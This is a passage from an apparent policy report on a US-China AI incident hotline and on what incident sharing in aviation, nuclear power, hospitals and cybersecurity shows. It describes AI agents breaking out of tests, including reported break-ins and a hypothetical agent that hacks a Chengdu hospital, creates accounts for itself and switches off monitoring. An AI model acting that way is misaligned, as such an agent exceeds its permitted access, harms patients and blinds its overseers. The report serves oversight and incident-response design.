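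This fails the test of separate contact points, at least until the governments appoint other people to run the incident channel. The trade talks are also under strain. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the threats to improved relations include the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal.

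Running the AI dialogue through the trade teams has some advantages. The teams had met eight times by September, so they know each other, and they have the authority to settle things. A new technical office would have neither advantage at first. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the trade talks are one of the few places where they already have it. But if the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may stop too.

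### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, an investor whom the news agency AFP interviewed before the summit, asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line. The public statements answer neither question, and EconoTimes adds that they do not explain what should happen after an alert.

Experts suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

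If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Under Chan's, the line could go unused for years, and its staff would then first use it in an emergency. Triolo's would give them practice. But each notice would reveal a lapse at a national champion to a rival government, which gives both governments a reason to send fewer notices than they promised.

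The October definition from the US agencies would be hard to use across a border because it covers only uninstructed actions, and a country that suffers a break-in cannot tell at first whether anyone ordered it. A threshold based on effects, such as a hospital losing access to its records, would let both sides apply the same rule to what they can see.

Some of the most dangerous errors might fall outside all of these definitions. War on the Rocks describes a case from spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, in which an AI system produced an intelligence report that was wrong and that almost led to war with China. No agent had escaped from a test, and the AI system's developer may not have known about the error. Only the armed forces that used the report could have warned anyone, and they would be the least likely to do so.

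A government also can't pass on what its own developers have not reported. Triolo says that both countries need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. The American process was still in preparation in the autumn. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 calls for arrangements to share AI vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. China's binding rules on cyber incidents mostly apply to whoever runs the affected network, so a Chinese hospital must report a break-in, but a Chinese developer whose agent breaks into an American hospital may have no equally clear duty to report it.

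### Who should run the line

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. He believes it could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command or something similarly critical, communication should quickly reach both leaders. Engineers might need a day to establish what an agent had done, but a president might have to decide within minutes whether the country was under attack.

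The line could satisfy both Triolo and Sisson if engineers ran it every day and had written instructions about when to alert someone senior. Agreeing on those instructions in advance is the difficult part, because an engineer who escalates too readily turns technical faults into diplomatic events, while one who waits for certainty may leave leaders to learn of a crisis from the news.

A channel also depends on both sides answering, and one worry is that Beijing would stop doing so after a serious incident. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases China withdrew from contact to show displeasure, and a technical channel would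 have to avoid being suspended for that reason.

These precedents involved deliberate acts by a government that Beijing wanted to punish. If a runaway agent were still moving through Chinese networks, refusing the call would deprive China of advice on how to stop it. But Chinese officials would have to decide whether to answer while the public might be demanding a response.

Prominent Chinese scientists have supported a more ambitious plan than a hotline. In September 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed a joint statement in Venice with Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio. They called for agreements through which national AI safety authorities would directly coordinate incident reporting, advanced model registration, and emergency plans. This is closer to Triolo's idea than to a line between political leaders. But the signatories don't speak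 for the Chinese government, and they wrote before either the US or China had said who would use a channel.

American expectations are modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content at first with a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

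### A hypothetical case: an agent in a hospital

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the hotline "a step in the right direction". If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, he asked, how would Washington or Beijing assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way?

An American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on machines that have internet access by mistake. The agent decides that the file it needs is on the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Without being told to, it breaks in, creates accounts for itself and switches off a monitoring program, which causes the hospital's laboratory system to fail.

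| Beijing time | Hospital and Chinese authorities | American developer | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 21:00 | Have noticed nothing | Its logs record the break-in, but nobody is reading them | Has heard nothing |
| Tuesday, 01:00 | The laboratory system fails, and staff find strange accounts controlled from rented servers in the United States | Has noticed nothing | Has heard nothing |
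| Tuesday, 05:00 | Officials know how the intruder got in, and that nobody has demanded a ransom | Has noticed nothing | Could ask its own agencies whether they ordered an attack, but has no reason to |
| Friday, 09:00 | Have a detailed record of what the intruder did on the hospital's machines | Engineers find the agent's logs and realise what happened | Knows whatever the developer has reported |

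The Chinese side would hear about it quickly because Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within one hour, and most other operators to do so within four. Those limits have applied since November 2025. The developer's delay is also realistic. In July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in four days after Hugging Face announced it.

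For three days, Chinese officials know about the harm but not its cause, and a skilled intrusion from American servers with no ransom demand looks to them a lot like the work of a foreign state. The American government can find out that it didn't order an attack but can't explain who did what. The developer could explain it but doesn't know that anybody needs the explanation.

Bessent described a channel for warnings about a country's own models, but on Tuesday morning the United States has no warning to send. The useful message then is a question from Beijing to Washington about who controls certain servers. A channel that carries only warnings would go unused until Friday.

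#### How much a message proves

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. How much a message should change their minds depends on how likely they would be to receive it in each case.

| What Beijing hears on Tuesday | Likelihood if it was an attack | Likelihood if it was an accident | Resulting chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
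| A denial, after Beijing asks | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| An unprompted American warning | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| No unprompted warning | 98% | 70% | 58% |

The last column is the likelihood under an attack divided by the sum of both likelihoods. A denial is almost no evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. An unprompted warning is very strong evidence of innocence, because a government rarely reports its own attack before the victim has worked out who was responsible.

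A channel would also allow China to draw conclusions from silence. Without one, China would expect no warning, and its suspicion of an attack would stay at 50%. With one, its suspicion would rise to 58% if no warning came, or to 91% if American developers became good enough to catch and report 90% of such accidents in time. War on the Rocks lists early warning of hostility, from departures from expected behaviour, as a benefit of confidence-building measures. But if a developer fails to notice its own agent, the same inference could lead China to treat an accident as an attack. American officials would have to be honest about how often their developers miss such accidents, so that China doesn't read too much into silence.

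#### Government to government

China could use the line that Trump and Xi agreed to and ask its question at 05:00 on Tuesday, Monday afternoon in Washington. American officials could check with their own agencies and ask the company that rents out the servers for the customer's name. US law lets such a company voluntarily give the government customer records in an emergency that endangers life, and a failing hospital laboratory may well qualify. With luck, officials could reach the developer that evening, and its engineers could stop the agent and tell the hospital which accounts to close.

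This design includes people who can restrain retaliation, and it can reach the leaders within minutes if patients start to die. But officials may want to clear every sentence before sending it. Each side might also withhold details to protect its intelligence agencies or its position in the trade talks. An American official who truthfully says "we are looking into it" also sounds the same as one who is stalling.

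#### Safety institute to safety institute

Technical staff could recognise sooner that the intruder is an AI agent. An agent may work faster than any human could sustain, leave notes for itself, and search a hospital's systems for something that only makes sense as the answer to a test. Staff at an American institute that tests models would know whom to call at each developer.

They could also offer better evidence than a denial. The Chinese side could pick 50 moments from the hospital's records and send only the times. The American side would reply with the agent's commands at those times, taken from the developer's logs. If the commands match, the logs are almost certainly genuine, and neither side has had to hand over everything. This would establish which system broke in, but it wouldn't prove that nobody had ordered the break-in, because a government could give an agent an order and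 keep it out of the logs. The developer's record of how the test was set up would help, but that is easier to forge.

The existing institutions are a problem for a US-China incident channel. The American testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. Its closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes that started in 2025. It is better suited to joint research than to answering urgent calls at any hour. Neither institution can promise that its government will refrain from acting.

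#### Developer to developer

The American developer would need to reach someone other than Chinese developers. DeepSeek or Alibaba could learn how the agent had escaped and check their own tests for the same mistake, but they don't run the hospital. If an unknown American company messaged the hospital's staff directly and asked them to close certain accounts, the message would look like another attack. The developer would do better to go through China's national response team.

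On Tuesday morning the developer has nothing to send because it doesn't yet know what its agent has done, so a line between developers does little to help the response. It could still be the best way to share the lessons afterwards, because engineers could discuss test designs without officials from either side taking part. Both governments might read the messages anyway, and American export rules could forbid some of them, as members of FIRST, the association of incident response teams, discovered.

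The three designs therefore fit different stages of the same incident. The governments can use their line to raise Tuesday's question and prevent retaliation, the institutes can examine the evidence, and the following month the developers can compare their findings. Adding technical staff to the line the two governments have already agreed to would cover the first two stages without creating another institution.

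### What technical exchange may give away

Each of these exchanges gives a rival some information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine when cooperation on safety research becomes a security risk. They look at whether it would:

- advance dangerous capabilities;
- expose sensitive information;
- give the other side an opening to do harm.

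They argue that whether rivals should cooperate on AI safety depends on the area, so a government should neither welcome nor refuse such cooperation as a whole. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together.

The hospital case contains the same range of risks. The server addresses and account names reveal very little, and the hospital needs them first. The flaw the agent used is more sensitive, because either government could use it against other networks before anyone fixes it. The agent's full transcript is the most sensitive. It would show how capable the model is and how the developer monitors it, and it could help a competitor copy the model.

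China would also be giving away sensitive information. The hospital's records contain patients' data and a map of its network, and they show how quickly Chinese defenders notice an intruder. Chinese law restricts the transfer of such data abroad and requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign police force or court. If the FBI were the American recipient, the hospital might not be allowed to send its logs at all.

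*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know little and will share little. Gathering intelligence would also conflict with a purely technical mandate.

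The findings of Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with the items that the two governments have left undefined. They could agree on a reporting form, a threshold, a list of contacts and a schedule of test messages without revealing anything about a particular model. They could also agree in advance on how to compare logs and practise on an invented incident, because a fair comparison is much harder to design during a real emergency, such as a hospital outage.

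Even this work would reveal some information. A low threshold suggests that a country expects to detect small incidents, and its refusal to include a kind of event hints at what it wants to hide. These disclosures seem much less serious than the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, though a government that believes it is well ahead in AI may disagree.

### Singapore's proposal

A third country could act as an intermediary so that the United States and China would not have to share incident information directly with each other. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary cross-border pilot for AI incidents. Singapore has good relations with both countries, and in 2025 it hosted a meeting at which researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on priorities for safety research. The priorities included methods of assessing risk that competitors could safely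 develop together.

In the hospital case, a host in Singapore could receive the suspicious server addresses from China's response team and ask every participating developer to check them, without naming the hospital. The American developer would search its logs on Tuesday instead of Friday. The Chinese government would not have to tell the US government that a hospital was down, and the developer could reply through the host while the US government decided what to say.

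A neutral exchange works only if the right developers take part. Singapore already has an agreement with Anthropic, one of the most important American laboratories. The exchange would also need Chinese developers to join early, before it came to look like an American project. If membership is voluntary, the developer whose agent caused the damage may not be a member, so the host could not treat silence as a sign that no developer was involved.

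American export rules and China's reporting duties would still apply to messages sent to Singapore, even if it is neutral ground. Singapore could write rules for how the host handles a report, but it would need written assurances from the US and Chinese governments about what they will demand from companies that send reports. Getting those assurances would be a more useful first result of the pilot than recruiting many members.

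## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power, hospitals and cybersecurity

Nobody has yet measured whether sharing incident reports makes AI safer, so advocates cite evidence from older industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defends this approach, arguing that the science of AI is still too immature to rely on alone and that policymakers should also use history and case comparisons.

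The claim that incident sharing "works in aviation" can mean that it leads people to report more, helps them respond faster, reduces deaths and losses, or builds trust between the parties. Advocates often cite evidence for one of these effects as if it proved another.

### Aviation

The fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, and officials credit much of the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). According to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union set up a joint team in January 1997 to coordinate their safety work. The FAA and the industry formed CAST the same year. Its members work out what causes fatal accidents and agree on remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. They had agreed on more than 100 remedies by 2018.

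The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures risk by counting each accident as the share of people aboard who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a planeload. The 65 accidents in its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 planeloads. One more crash without survivors would have raised that 23-year total by 7%.

Deaths also vary widely from year to year. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on US airlines in 1996, 1 in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the September 11 hijackings) and none in 2002. There were 3 in 2008, so comparing only 1998 and 2008 would show no improvement. The 83% figure presumably compares averages or estimates, but the FAA doesn't explain the calculation where it quotes the figure.

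Flying became much safer. US airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, according to National Transportation Safety Board figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. It is much harder to tell how much of this improvement was due to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) attributes the 83% to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". A 2016 document from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has the same wording. People who quote the number tend to leave out these other causes.

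One of the other causes was a device that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground, as TWA Flight 514 was before it crashed and killed everyone on board. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working version had ever had such an accident. CAST recommended the device, but the FAA also made it compulsory on airliners, so the rule might have saved the same lives without CAST.

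Flying was also getting safer worldwide. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the risk as one in 350,000 for 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million for 1988–1997 and one in 2.7 million for 1998–2007. The trend had therefore been under way for about thirty years when CAST started.

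If the American risk would have halved anyway, 50% of it would have remained. It actually fell by 83%, leaving 17%, which is about a third of the 50%. CAST and everything else peculiar to the United States in that decade would together account for this further fall of about two-thirds. The estimate is rough because the two measures aren't identical, but it is consistent with CAST having had a substantial effect.

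The 83% figure also can't show whether the FAA met its own target, because it uses a different measure and end date. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the FAA announced in 1998 that it aimed to cut fatal accidents per million flight hours by 80% by 2007.

#### Pooled airline data

The 83% figure is mainly evidence that competitors can study published accidents together and act on the results. During the decade in question, CAST worked largely from investigations of past accidents, which the US government publishes. The confidential exchange of near misses mostly came later, so the figure provides little evidence about it. The FAA's programme for pooling airline data, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in about 2008, as the decade was ending.

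The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines flight data and voluntary reports from airlines with government records. By 2018 its contributors operated 99% of US airline flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' confidential data, so competitors can't browse each other's records. As of 2018, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had based its 22 most recent remedies on ASIAS findings.

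According to the FAA's account of one of these cases, voluntary reports showed that the ground-proximity device sometimes raised an alarm when pilots thought they were in no danger, and that pilots were starting to disregard it. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that set off the false alarms. CAST then designed two remedies, and pilots reported fewer false alarms. A single airline with only its own reports might have dismissed the false alarms as a problem specific to one airport.

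This is good evidence that sharing revealed a problem and led to a repair. The number of reported false alarms fell, though the FAA doesn't say by how much, and this doesn't show whether sharing reduced deaths.

Pooled data can also go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had those records but had not moved the helicopter route.

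### Nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and shut off the emergency cooling pumps. The reactor was running at low power and they caught the mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wrote memos urging that other plants be warned, but no effective warning went out. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

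American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Plants send INPO reports of unusual events. Its analysts pick out the significant ones and tell every operator what happened and what to change. Teams that include engineers from other plants visit each plant roughly every two years and check whether it has made those changes. The World Association of Nuclear Operators later copied much of INPO's design.

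INPO has three ways to put pressure on a plant:

- It gives each plant a grade from 1 to 5, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting.
- Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, requires INPO membership and sets premiums partly by grade.
- The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down.

The classic study is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by Joseph Rees, who interviewed people across the nuclear industry. He traces operators' cooperation to their shared reputation, hence the title. They judged one another by common professional standards, and executives cared a great deal about how their peers saw them.

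Rees also describes the limits of this pressure. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. Its criticism became effective only after the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant in 1987 on learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's two top executives left.

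US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. The shutdown rate is a better indicator of safety than output, because an unplanned shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, but neither measures the chance of a meltdown.

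Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island, such as those on training and control-room design. From the late 1990s, many reactors moved to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and a few large companies bought plants from small utilities. Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimate in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that these changes raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. INPO may well have contributed, especially in the 1980s, but nobody can separate its share from the regulator's.

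That reorganisation does suggest that AI developers could share incidents while competing. INPO's early members were mostly regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they had little to lose by being frank. The exchange continued after many of them began to compete. But electricity buyers don't choose a supplier by the safety of its reactor, whereas a company choosing an AI agent might well ask which developer's agents have broken into other people's computers.

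#### Secrecy and its critics

INPO doesn't publish its grades or its reports on individual plants. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for INPO event reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release such material. The reports stayed confidential, so operators could keep writing candidly.

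Critics answer that people who live near a plant can't find out what other nuclear operators think of it. The Peach Bottom case supports them, because INPO knew about the plant's problems long before the public did. So does the case of Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

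The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, so the public still gets some information about nuclear plants despite INPO's confidentiality. No government agency inspects AI developers in the same way, so a confidential body modelled on INPO would leave outsiders with much less information.

### Hospitals

Hospitals have run incident-reporting systems on a far larger scale. By the late 2010s, staff in the English health service were filing about two million reports a year. If collecting reports alone made patients safer, the effect should be visible at that scale.

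*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared reporting systems with other ways of finding errors and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 looked at what changed after people reported incidents. Some hospitals had changed a procedure or a piece of equipment, but the reviewers found little evidence that patients did better or that hospitals dealt with deeper causes, such as how managers ran a ward.

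Incident reporting in hospitals may help even though there is little proof that it does. Most studies covered one hospital or one department, where serious injuries from any particular cause are too rare for a study to detect a modest change. But if the effect were large, stronger evidence should have appeared after decades of reporting.

Hospital incident reports miss most of the harm to patients. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. This makes trends in reports almost impossible to interpret. Suppose 1,000 patients are harmed in a year and staff report 14% of the cases, or 140. If harm falls to 800 cases and staff start to report 28% of them, the number of reports rises by 60%, to 224, even though care has become safer.

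In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report. Fear can't explain those cases, and insulating reports from lawsuits wouldn't have led staff to report them. Congress had already passed strong legal protection in 2005, which keeps reports to approved patient-safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Stavropoulou and colleagues recommend explicit criteria for what counts as an incident, and reporting systems run by clinical teams instead of a central department.

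Anaesthesia is the encouraging exception. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project, in which reviewers read insurers' files on settled malpractice claims. They found that many patients had died in the same way, running short of oxygen while nobody noticed. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

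It is hard to tell how much the project contributed, because cheap oxygen monitors were spreading at the same time and the profession adopted monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings. Still, the anaesthetists had three advantages that a hospital-wide system usually lacks: their cases resembled one another, experts read each file, and the remedy was a device that any hospital could buy.

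The files also came from lawsuits and claims. Patients and their lawyers had forced the disclosure of the facts, and insurers had paid people to record them. If a safe harbour had prevented such claims, there would have been no files to study. Claims don't help with near misses, but for incidents with victims, this example suggests that liability and learning can support each other.

### Cybersecurity

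#### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Companies and agencies use it to exchange "indicators", which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The indicators are shared in a form that computers can read and act on immediately. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, describes the service's record.

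| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The two columns, participants and volume, hardly move together. In 2021 half the participants left, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year 10% of the remainder left and volume fell by 92%. Most of that second drop came from a single federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators and stopped in 2022, citing security concerns. According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA partly blamed that agency for the decline, while the inspector general also criticised CISA for failing to recruit and keep members.

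The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one member. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been little more than 2 million, which shows that an exchange like this can lose most of its content when one member stops sharing.

The number of indicators shared does not measure their usefulness. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) covered 2020, the peak year. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Participants were receiving more indicators than ever, but often without enough detail to act on them.

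The most important fact for the debate about insulation is that two-thirds of participants left even though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protected them from liability throughout the years in the table. Legal protection may be necessary for some firms, but it wasn't enough to keep most participants in the service.

The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That might be cheap if it prevents even one serious attack, but CISA hasn't shown whether it does. Auditors asked 135 participants for their views, but only 10 answered, all of them private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed called the service useful, though participants who had lost interest in it were presumably less likely to reply. The Record reported that an earlier audit couldn't establish what the service had cost because CISA lacked the records.

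The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), released in December, is more favourable, concluding that sharing improved during 2023 and 2024. But the inspectors tested whether agencies followed the law, for example by classifying information properly and removing personal details. An agency can meet these requirements without preventing any attacks. Congress may keep the service going regardless. According to MeriTalk, the defence bill that the House passed would require the government to maintain real-time sharing.

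#### Do members respond faster?

Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, come closest to measuring speed. They studied a platform run by Luxembourg's response team, where organisations jointly describe new threats. Typically, one organisation posts an observation and others add technical details until someone marks the description complete. The data covered the platform's whole history, with 39,639 threats and 1,908 organisations.

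Descriptions took less time to complete as the years went on. They were completed faster when more organisations took part and when those organisations had more experience, and more slowly when the threat was complicated. This is evidence that a larger group works faster. However, the researchers compared different threats instead of running an experiment, so other improvements over the same years could explain part of the gain. Members had marked only 57% of the threats as complete. The study also didn't measure whether defenders used the finished descriptions, which protect no one until they are used.

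The same data show how an exchange can survive free-riding. About 75% of the organisations had never contributed a threat to the whole community, though some may have shared in private groups that the researchers couldn't see. The economic models of the early 2000s predicted that firms would hold back, and most of these did, but ten organisations supplied 67% of the threats, which was enough to keep the exchange going. A group of six AI developers can't rely on a few active members in this way, because if one or two stayed silent, the group would lose a large part of what it could learn.

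*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examines whether sharing uncovers threats that defenders would otherwise miss. It studies the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, in which more than 4,000 volunteers compiled a public list of malicious internet addresses during the pandemic. Security companies already had most of the addresses. The coalition accepted an address only if existing detection services already suspected it, which kept out mistakes but also many of the volunteers' own discoveries. As a result, at most 3.6% of the list was related to COVID-19.

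The coalition's volunteers added most through the small COVID-related part of their list, where they had knowledge that the commercial services lacked. Existing systems contained only 25.1% of those addresses when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list, according to *Helping hands*. An AI exchange that accepted only behaviour a second developer had already confirmed could make the same mistake and miss new kinds of failure, which start with one developer.

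No study reviewed here shows that joining an ISAC makes a firm respond faster or suffer fewer breaches. *Network Effects and Data Breaches* (Maasberg and Liu, 2015) proposes testing whether breaches at American retailers became rarer as the retailers' ISAC grew and sent out more alerts, but it reports no results.

ISACs make stronger claims for themselves. Weiss (2020), then Health-ISAC's chief security officer, reports in *Health-ISAC Members Prove To Be Resilient and Avoid the Wall of Shame* that the organisation checked a government list of 2,673 health-care breaches and found that almost all of them happened to non-members. Even from a neutral source, this would be weak evidence that membership helps, because most health-care organisations don't belong. If 5% of them were members and membership had no effect, 95% of the breaches would still happen to non-members. Firms that join probably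 also spend more on security to begin with.

Lawfare introduced a collection of cases from several sectors in which shared information let an organisation avoid harm. The cases prove that sharing can prevent harm, but they can't show how often it does, or how often nobody acted on a warning, because the collectors were looking for successes.

Wattal's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes a study of more than 3,000 US hospitals between 2010 and 2015, some of which joined networks for exchanging patients' records. The study compared changes in breaches at hospitals that joined and hospitals that didn't, and found that joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. These networks carry medical records, not incident reports, so the result isn't evidence that ISACs work. But the same method could properly test ISACs if they released the dates on which their members joined.

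### The evidence on four outcomes

| | More reporting | Faster response | Less harm | More trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Strong | Good individual cases | Large fall with several causes | Suggestive |
| Nuclear power | Every operator takes part | Plausible; no public measurement | Better plant performance, no comparison group | Good interview evidence |
| Hospitals | Millions of reports, but most harm goes unreported | Some local repairs | Little evidence | Little evidence |
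| Cybersecurity | Depends on a few contributors | Faster descriptions of threats | No reliable measurement | Mixed; most AIS participants left |

The strongest evidence is that incident-sharing systems increase reporting, and it comes mainly from NASA's system for pilots. The evidence that reports lead to a response consists of well-documented cases, with hardly any measurements. In a 2017 case described by the FAA, an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it themselves. They said they had seen only the taxiway's lights, and investigators found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The box could then be fixed before the next crew arrived.

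Hospitals have the most formal studies of whether incident sharing reduces harm, and the least encouraging results. Harm has declined impressively in aviation and nuclear power, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the decline is due to sharing. Sharing may work in those two industries and not in hospitals, or careful studies of aviation might have had disappointing results too.

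Trust is the hardest to judge, because it can be a cause of sharing as well as a result. The FAA reports that one major airline gave inspectors open access to dozens of its live safety databases, knowing the inspectors might find violations. An airline wouldn't have done this in 1975, when pilots refused to trust the FAA with their reports. Decades of exchange probably helped build this trust, as did the FAA's decision to respond to honest mistakes with training instead of fines. A sharing body might not produce the same trust without a similar change in enforcement.

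### What AI developers have and lack

Four conditions might explain why the fields differ.

| | Frequent, comparable events | Staff who analyse reports | Power to secure a fix | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the FAA | Yes; NASA and MITRE |
| Nuclear power | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through grades, insurance and the NRC | No; operators own INPO |
| Hospitals | Frequent but very varied | Usually too few | Depends on each hospital | Varies |
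| Automated Indicator Sharing | Frequent, with little context | Mostly automated | No | No; a federal agency |
| AI developers | Partly | Inside each company | No | Not yet |

Four fields are too few to prove which conditions matter, but they suggest that a neutral host may not be essential, since INPO belongs to the companies it grades. Analysts and a way to get problems fixed seem more important. Aviation and nuclear power have both, while in hospitals and cybersecurity both are weak or missing. The collision in Washington also fits this pattern, because the FAA had the reports and the power to act on them but failed to do so.

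AI developers have plenty of minor events to compare, because new jailbreaks appear constantly and many work on several companies' models. Serious control incidents are much rarer. The three break-ins that Anthropic found amount to one for every 47,000 test runs it searched. Such incidents are also harder to compare than two landings at the same airport, because each developer has its own models, tools and test machines. A common reporting form would help, and the hospitals' experience suggests that it should give concrete examples of what to report.

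Each large AI developer employs people who can analyse an incident, but the industry lacks a shared team that reads everyone's reports and looks for patterns across companies, as the staff of ASIAS and INPO do. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't said how many analysts it has or how much of the underlying material they see.

The largest gap is that sharing bodies can't ensure that developers fix a problem. A member of the Forum can read a warning and do nothing. No sharing body visits developers to check whether they acted, and the White House Accord doesn't require its auditors to follow up on other companies' incidents. INPO's visits would be a natural model, though developers would have to let engineers from a competitor, or from a body that competitors fund, inspect their test systems.

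Insurance could supply some of the pressure. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers might need a dedicated mutual insurer, roughly like the one nuclear operators own. It could charge more to a developer that ignored known failures. But nuclear operators knew that the NRC could close a plant that INPO had failed to reform, and AI developers face no regulator with a comparable record of using such power.

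## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about sharing

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test of incident sharing, but a more direct one than the record of older industries, because several developers had similar accidents within a few months and at least some of the dates are public.

### The timeline

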